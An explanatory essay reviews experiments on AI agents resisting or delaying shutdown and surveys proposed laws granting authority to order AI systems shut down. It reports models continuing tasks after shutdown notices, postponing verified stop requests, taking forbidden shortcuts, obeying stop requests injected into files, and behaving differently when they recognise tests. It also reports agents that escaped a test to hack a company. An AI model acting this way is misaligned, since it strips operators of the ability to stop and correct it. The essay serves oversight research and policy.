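In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model was told in a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

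Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user told the models to comply with a shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the user added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% when the user gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction", which is still 20 times the failure rate that test ranges allow for flight termination equipment.

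### The case for ambiguity

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, thought it might simply have been unclear which instruction the models should follow, since the same user had asked them to finish the problems. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they recreated an early version of the experiment and ran each variant 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the user told the model | Complied immediately |
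|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a notice arrives | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, and here is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The test counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that the model resisted in the other 93% of runs. When given the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs.

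Gemini's written reasoning supports this explanation. In 89% of the runs where it received a warning and still did not comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, and the player assumes the announcement is another puzzle. They conclude that the experiment is poor evidence of a drive to survive, though they accept that unclear instructions could cause real accidents.

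Commenters on the post objected that an agent which avoids shutdown to finish its task is doing exactly what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. A clear instruction to allow shutdown may outweigh the agent's reason to avoid it without removing that reason, and nobody can write an instruction for every situation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda reply that they would worry much more about a goal that a model carried from one task to the next than about one its user had just given it. Better instructions can fix the problem when the goal comes from the user, but may not when the model carries the goal between tasks.

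Conflicting instructions explain some other experiments less easily. One commenter quotes a 2025 Anthropic study in which most models acted against a plan to replace them, even though they had no explicit goal and the new model would have the same goals. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning and the models' distrust of the set-up. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which models protected other models from shutdown, even though the prompts did not stress finishing the task.

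Thorstad gives four reasons for not treating the maths experiment as evidence about catastrophes:

- Carrying on did no significant harm, so it says little about what a model would do if carrying on were disastrous.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- The difficulty lay largely with Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky.
- Further clarification eliminated the behaviour in the DeepMind experiments.

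Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, the model that clearer instructions had helped least, which weakens the last point. They also found that their own clarified prompts worked better than the original researchers', so an operator can't easily tell in advance which wording is clear enough. The low stakes make both resistance and compliance harder to interpret, since resisting only let these models finish a few maths problems.

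### When the permitted route is blocked

More ordinary tasks produce much lower rates. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven computing jobs of the kind a remote assistant might do. Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In two jobs, the shortcut was to interfere with a planned shutdown, either of a training run or of the machine the agent was using. The other jobs had shortcuts such as spending another team's budget.

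The models took the forbidden shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the researchers blocked the approved procedure, so that the agent could finish only by taking the shortcut, the rate rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference.

This suggests that an agent is more likely to break a rule when obeying it means failing the task. The researchers repeated the three jobs with the highest rates on the two Gemini models, again blocking the approved procedure, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the agent to report the obstacle, stating the rule in the prompt, or counting a report of the obstacle as finishing the job. The samples are small, but any organisation could easily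 adopt these measures. They may also help with stop requests, if agents learn that unfinished work is an acceptable result.

### A stop request with a signature

An agent may also have a good reason to ignore a request to stop. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads (prompt injection), so an agent that obeyed every request to stop would be easy to disable. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a way to tell genuine requests from injected ones. Thornley, who proved the theorems on resistance, co-wrote the paper.

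Each test goes as follows:

1. The researchers take a recording of an agent at work, including its messages and the results of its commands, and cut it off at some point.
2. A control program writes a stop request and signs it with a private key, together with the time and a label for the task.
3. The model under test receives the recording up to the cut, followed by the request. Its instructions already identify the operator's key.
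4. The model can stop, postpone the stop, refuse it, or ask the control program to check the signature. After a check, it gets one more reply.
5. The researchers count the model as non-compliant if it postpones, refuses or issues more commands for its task. The control program never carries out those commands.

The signature serves the same purpose as authentication on a weapon's stop command. It covers the task and the time as well as the words, so an attacker can't reuse it for a different request.

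The recordings came from three sources. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix faults in real software projects. In Terminal-Bench 2, an agent does difficult jobs by typing commands. SWE-chat contains real developers' conversations with coding agents. Combining seven models, 50 recordings from each source, six versions of the request and ten cuts gave 63,000 tests.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
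|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| **All models** | **0.8%** | **3.6%** | **1.4%** |

These rates leave out replies in which the agent neither stopped nor clearly continued, such as an empty message or a command in the wrong format. When they are included, 3.2% of replies on SWE-bench, 9.7% on Terminal-Bench and 3.3% on SWE-chat did not register a stop. An engineer testing an emergency stop would probably count an unclear reply as a failure, because it does not show that the machine has halted.

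How often a model disregards stop requests in one kind of work is a poor guide to how often it will in another. Qwen was 13 times as likely to disregard a stop request on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench, although the two benchmarks also required different replies and used different scoring rules. Qwen's compliance also depended on the wording of the request. On Terminal-Bench, it failed to comply with 27% of requests that cited an emergency elsewhere in the company, but only 2% of those that said the task had been cancelled.

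### Why agents carried on

Biyani and colleagues had another AI model sort the non-compliant replies by the reason each one gave.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Agrees to stop, but chooses "postpone" | 1.8% | 0% | 18.5% |
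| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| None | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

Some of these failures look like confusion. An agent that agrees to stop and then chooses "postpone" may have picked the wrong command. After a warning that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop at once, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

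Suspicion is a better reason not to comply, but most of the agents that voiced it did not check the request's signature. Other agents checked the signature, learned that the request was genuine, and still carried on or asked for a delay. This happened in about 300 tests and accounted for 61% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. In one case, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

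A human employee might ask for the same delay, and in an office it would often be reasonable. But the request was to stop immediately, and an agent usually can't know why its operator is in a hurry. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of a recording to 1.2% in the last tenth, as more agents replied that they had nearly finished. An operator who wants agents to save their work could add a separate, slower stop, like the controlled halts on factory machines.

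The reasons agents give for not stopping may not be the real causes, especially as half of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench included no reason. The stated reasons still suggest what to change first. Agents could check every request they doubt, and they could be instructed that a verified stop request overrides unfinished work.

### Unsigned requests

The most useful result comes from an earlier round of tests, in which the six requests arrived as plain text that the agent could not verify. Biyani and colleagues also hid a stop request in files and database results that agents read while working. The right response to this hidden request was to continue. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

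| Model | Did not comply, signed requests | Did not comply, unsigned requests | Obeyed hidden requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

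This is the familiar conflict between failed stops and false stops. Gemini nearly always stopped for its operator, but it also usually stopped for anyone who could get a sentence into one of its files. Qwen did not stop for any of the hidden requests, but it also failed to stop for almost half of the genuine ones.

The effect of the signatures is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the unsigned tests counted unclear replies as failures and the signed ones did not. If both counted them, Fable 5 would fail to register a stop 6.1% of the time with signatures and 23.0% without, still a large increase. About half of its unsigned failures came from the budget warning alone. DeepSeek would do much worse with signatures, failing 28.5% of the time instead of 6.7%, perhaps because the extra instructions confused it.

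The conflict is also less severe for some models than the overall rates imply. Every hidden request said, in the same words, that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. When the agents received an unsigned request with this wording in the normal way, Fable 5 complied 96% of the time, and Kimi and DeepSeek always did. These three models rarely obeyed the hidden version, so they could often distinguish a message sent to them from text in a file. The exact rates are uncertain because each model received only 50 genuine and 32 hidden requests.

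Signatures should let an agent obey genuine stop requests and reject forged ones, but every request in the signed tests was genuine, so nobody yet knows how often agents would obey a forged request when they could check it. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped in nearly all of its signed tests on Terminal-Bench but had the signature checked in only 7% of them. A signature doesn't protect an agent that stops without checking it. The control program could solve this by checking every request itself and passing on only the valid ones.

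### Many agents at once

A failure rate that seems negligible for one agent can be a serious problem for a company that runs many. Suppose a company tells 1,200 agents to stop, and each has a 0.3% chance of carrying on, about the rate for GPT-5.6-Sol on Terminal-Bench. On average,

1,200 × 0.003 = 3.6

agents will continue. If the agents fail independently, the chance that all of them stop is

0.997¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7%

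The company would need a failure rate of about 1 in 120,000 per agent to have a 99% chance that all 1,200 stop. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 360,000 tests with no failures. By the same calculation, the 1,000 perfect runs in the DeepMind experiment rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%.

Agents that share a model and receive the same message are unlikely to fail independently. If the model handles the wording badly, many could keep working at the same time. At Qwen's rates on Terminal-Bench, about 330 of the 1,200 agents would ignore a message about an emergency elsewhere in the company, while about 28 would ignore one about a cancelled task.

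A second request to stop would fix most random failures, since only about 0.01 of the 3.6 remaining agents would be expected to ignore it too. It would help less with an agent that put its work ahead of the request. For those agents, the company needs a way to stop them without their cooperation, such as cutting off the model or revoking their credentials.

### Agents that recognise a test

All of these agents were working on harmless tasks, mostly programming. In ShutdownMod they were also continuing a recording, sometimes of another model's work, and choosing to stop did not shut down a running system. Agents with more to lose, or with goals picked up in training, might behave differently.

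AI agents might also behave differently if they know they are being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two AI models to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The averages were 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of real use from another collection scored 0.81, so the replayed SWE-chat conversations looked about as natural as real ones. But the two models were outside judges, and the agents being tested may have noticed other clues.

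Developers report the same difficulty with their newest models in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that the card barely explains how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

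If an agent can tell when it is being tested, its measured rate of failing to stop could be much too low. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and always stops in those. If it fails to stop in 0.3% of all tests, it fails in 3% of the tests it mistakes for real work, ten times the published rate. The published rate could also be too high if the agent is less careful in tests because it thinks nothing is at stake.

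ShutdownMod also begins when the shutdown request arrives, so an agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. Biyani and colleagues suggest testing for this by letting agents influence whether and when the request comes.

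## Who may order an AI system to be shut down

Even if an agent reliably obeys authorised requests to stop, someone must have the authority to make them. Developers can switch off their own models, but they lose money by shutting down something customers pay for. In 2026, American politicians proposed several laws that would let officials order a shutdown. By then the US government had forced one company to withdraw two models, using a law written for another purpose.

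### Older duties and promises

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring an off switch. Article 14 requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to let the people overseeing a system interrupt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or helps control a power grid. The requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May EU legislators agreed to postpone it to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts.

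Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the stop button to the organisation using the system, not to officials. The article applies only to particular uses of AI, so it does not cover a general-purpose model unless someone builds the model into a high-risk system.

The European Commission has a separate power, enforceable since 2 August 2026, to tell a provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power suits a slow dispute better than an emergency, because the Commission would normally evaluate the model or talk to the provider first. A withdrawal would end access in Europe without stopping the model elsewhere.

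In 2024, the California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which would have barred developers from training a very large model until they could "promptly enact a full shutdown." A full shutdown meant halting the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies of open-weight models on other people's machines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

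Earlier that year, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company set for itself. No outsider could enforce these thresholds, though some newspapers called the promise a kill switch.

### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The order concerned access by foreign nationals. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of all its users, so it closed the models to everyone until 1 July.

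This is the only large test so far of a government ordering a commercial AI model off, and the order worked because one company controlled all access to the models. But officials did not have to find hidden copies or overcome a system that resisted shutdown, so the episode is weak evidence about how they would cope with a rogue system.

The stop was also much broader than the order, since American users lost the models too. Customers could switch to older or rival models, so how much each customer lost depended on how much better the withdrawn ones were. For example, a firm with 200 employees who each saved half an hour a day by using the newest model instead of an older one would have lost 1,200 hours of work over the 12 weekdays between the withdrawal and the return. A company that had built a product on one of the models could also have lost customers.

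Export law is a poor basis for an off switch. Congress wrote it to keep technology away from rivals, so it does not define a dangerous malfunction or require officials to choose the least disruptive remedy. Congress also exempted decisions under the main export statute from the ordinary rules on court review. Four days before the withdrawal, Heath (2026) argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that a new presidential order on AI had similar faults because it relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

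### The proposals of 2026

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, complains that the government has "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". On 23 July, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to remedy this, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

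Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the bill came out days after the news that an AI model had hacked another company. But the text on Lieu's website is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so the drafters probably weren't thinking of that incident. This may explain why the bill fits it awkwardly.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the California governor's executive order of 18 September revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the kill switch. According to *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026), the order started work on proposals, including a requirement for companies to develop an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models. It did not give anyone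 the power to shut down a model.

The resulting recommendations, published two months later, include a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that officials would use this power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

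| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| What must be stoppable | Systems that took over $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them | Large developers' models |
| Who gives the order | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | State officials |
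| On what grounds | A "covered incident" has occurred | An emergency in which the company does not act |
| How fast | The company must confirm the stop "as soon as practicable" | Immediately |
| With what review | The secretary reconsiders on request, and a federal appeals court can review the order | For the Legislature to settle |

None of this is law. Lieu's bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall, and it will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom is about to leave office, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, told Johnson's outlet, CalMatters, that he would move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

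Feldgoise and colleagues list two more federal proposals for AI kill switches, Senate bill 5417 and a bill from Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman from New Jersey. McEachran reports that Kean introduced his AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September, saying it was essential for humans to "remain in control". The milder Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced nine days earlier, would have NIST, the government's standards institute, develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents.

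### What would justify an order

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would pull the trigger, what the switch would shut off and when using it would be justified. Lieu's bill does answer the first of these, and it has a long answer to the last. A covered incident is any of the following, if it happens outside structured testing:

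- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The second of these is hard to meet, but the others require no harm. If a large company's coding agent delayed obeying a genuine stop request so that it could submit its work first, as one did in the ShutdownMod tests, it would arguably have interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction, and the secretary could act. A full shutdown would be hard to defend in such a case because the bill requires a proportionate response, although the secretary also decides what is proportionate.

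The bill may also exclude serious cases. It defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs by the time they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that the whole episode was part of a test, while the government would argue that the test ended when the agents got out. One sentence in the bill could settle the question before an emergency arises.

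Another problem is that the secretary can order a stop only after finding that an incident "has occurred". Lieu describes the power as covering models that pose a catastrophic risk, but the text does not let the secretary act merely because a catastrophe seems likely. This limit matters less than it might, because concealment or sabotage will often come before the worst harm.

California's trigger is shorter and vaguer. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, criticises both the state and federal plans for assuming that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe and act on it. Officials could at least publish examples of what would and would not qualify, though no definition will remove the need for judgement. Officials will be under pressure to act early. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw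 at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity.

### Who checks the person with the switch

A government that can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. This shows why outsiders need to see the reasons for a shutdown order, though it is not evidence that the June order was a punishment.

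Lieu's bill includes some protections against misuse. The secretary must report each order to Congress, along with the finding it is based on. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary then has five days to answer. If the secretary does not, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The order stays in force while the secretary reconsiders it. If it arrives at noon on a Monday and the company asks for reconsideration on Wednesday, the model could be off until the following Monday, when the company gets an answer from the same official who gave the order. If the danger is real, the order should stay in force, since suspending it during an appeal would give a rogue agent another week. But a mistaken or malicious order would also last a week unless the court stepped in sooner. An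 order that expired after a few days unless a judge extended it would be safer, for the same reason that expiring permits are safer for machines.

The bill would also leave export law unchanged, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could use the old one again, which requires no covered incident and involves less court review. To keep an administration from bypassing the bill's safeguards, Congress needs to make the new procedure the only way to order an emergency shutdown.

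A company might disobey a shutdown order, for which the maximum fine is $20 million a day. If it earned $50 billion a year from its models, it would take in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and still make money. The secretary can also refer the case to the attorney general, who can ask a court to intervene, but that takes time. DW, the German broadcaster, points out that the act would still depend on profit-driven companies cooperating.

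Developers may be more willing to use their own off switches if they expect to be liable for the damage their agents do, because delaying a shutdown would then cost them money too. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks by its agents.

### Hospitals and firms that depend on the model

A shutdown order affects people who have done nothing wrong. If 300 hospitals use a model to sort urgent messages, switching it off could injure patients within hours. An official would have to weigh those injuries against harm from the model, which might be harder to see.

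The usual approach is to restrict a system before shutting it down. Lieu's bill would require the secretary, when writing the rules, to consider measures such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. For the hospitals, the developer might stop the model from running commands but let it keep reading and sorting messages. That would end many kinds of attack by an agent, but it would not be enough if the model were also misleading the nurses. Officials therefore need to know what the fault is before they can choose a milder measure.

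The bill also requires the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. Companies must tell users about an order as far as practicable, but they do not have to give advance notice. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* cites a lawyer at the firm Reed Smith who said companies were already adding provisions like a kill switch to their contracts with AI suppliers.

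Drills would show whether these arrangements work. Test ranges send a real radio command in the last hour before a launch. A developer could likewise switch off service in one region for ten minutes at a quiet time, then check how long the shutdown took and which customers could not cope. Lieu's bill requires companies to stay able to stop a model and has officials verify the shutdown after a real order, but it does not explicitly require drills. California's panel would require developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down.

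Someone independent should watch the demonstration. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies, which can choose whether to work with them again. The panel suggests considering whether state officials should assign auditors to companies. It would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Lieu's bill would allow 15 days, which is longer than it took OpenAI, after the break-in at Hugging Face, to discover that its agents were responsible.

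### Orders that reach the wrong company

Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. If American officials decided tomorrow that they had to cut the power to an escaped AI, neither the federal government nor a state could lawfully do so quickly. If private firms would not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to go to court.

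In their example of a rogue agent, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, retrains it and runs it on rented machines. The developer has no control over the retrained agent or the hardware. Lieu's bill would handle this case badly. The firm would almost certainly earn less than $500 million a year from the system, so the bill would not let the secretary order it to do anything. The developer would probably be large enough to be covered, but it could not carry out a shutdown order. The data centre's owner could turn off the machines but may not be a covered company either.

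The revenue threshold is meant to spare small businesses, and the Reed Smith lawyer expects few companies to reach it. It would also spare a well-funded laboratory that had trained a very powerful model and sold nothing. The secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could narrow these gaps then. It would be simpler to let emergency orders apply to whoever controls the machines, whatever their income, and limit the expensive ongoing duties to large developers.

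### Britain and the models it does not run

In September 2026, the British government rejected calls for a national kill switch (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). The main argument, given in the headline, is that a country that restrained its own AI would still face superintelligent systems built in the United States.

Britain cannot rely on its own off switch for protection from an American model. The British government cannot order a data centre in Texas to close, and if the developer refuses to help, Britain can only block the connections it knows about. A national shutdown power could still be useful, because some AI systems run in British data centres, and British banks and hospitals give agents access to their networks. An official with the authority to cut off that access could limit the damage in Britain even while the model kept running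 abroad.

Writers also disagree about whether U.S. states should have this power. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress, not the states, must act because the technology is central to national security and foreign relations. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens.

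California has an unusually strong practical claim to this power, since several of the largest developers have their headquarters there and would find its orders hard to ignore. But a shutdown ordered by California would also cut off a hospital in Ohio that uses the system, and the hospital's patients have no vote in California. The state and federal governments could also give opposite orders, for instance if California wanted a model shut down while a federal agency was using it to defend a power grid. Congress is better placed to decide who should have this power. Until it does, letting a state order a shutdown only when the developer refuses to act seems better than having no emergency procedure.

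### What a chain of command settles in advance

Armed forces avoid many of these arguments because they settle authority before they use a weapon. The military owns the weapon, its personnel operate it, and a known commander can order them to stop. At a test range, the safety officer has the authority before launch to destroy a missile that fails in flight, even if it belongs to someone else.

Commanders in the Patriot shootdowns did not lose time working out who had authority over the missiles, but the shootdowns showed that clear authority does not guarantee a good decision.

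A civilian agent can have several owners at once. A French company might run it on a rented American server, using a Chinese open-weight model and a software supplier in India. Each firm controls part of the system and answers to a different government, and the firms may not know about each other's emergency plans. A civilian government also cannot simply copy the military's method, because halting a model takes away a service that belongs to other people, whereas a commander who halts a drone gives up the army's own property. A civilian order therefore needs published grounds and an appeal, unlike a battlefield order.

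Much of the rest could be settled beforehand. Eran Kahana of Stanford told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. A regulator could require anyone running powerful agents to register who operates the model, who owns the machines and who at each firm can stop the agents at any hour. The register would be useful whichever government gains the authority to order a shutdown.
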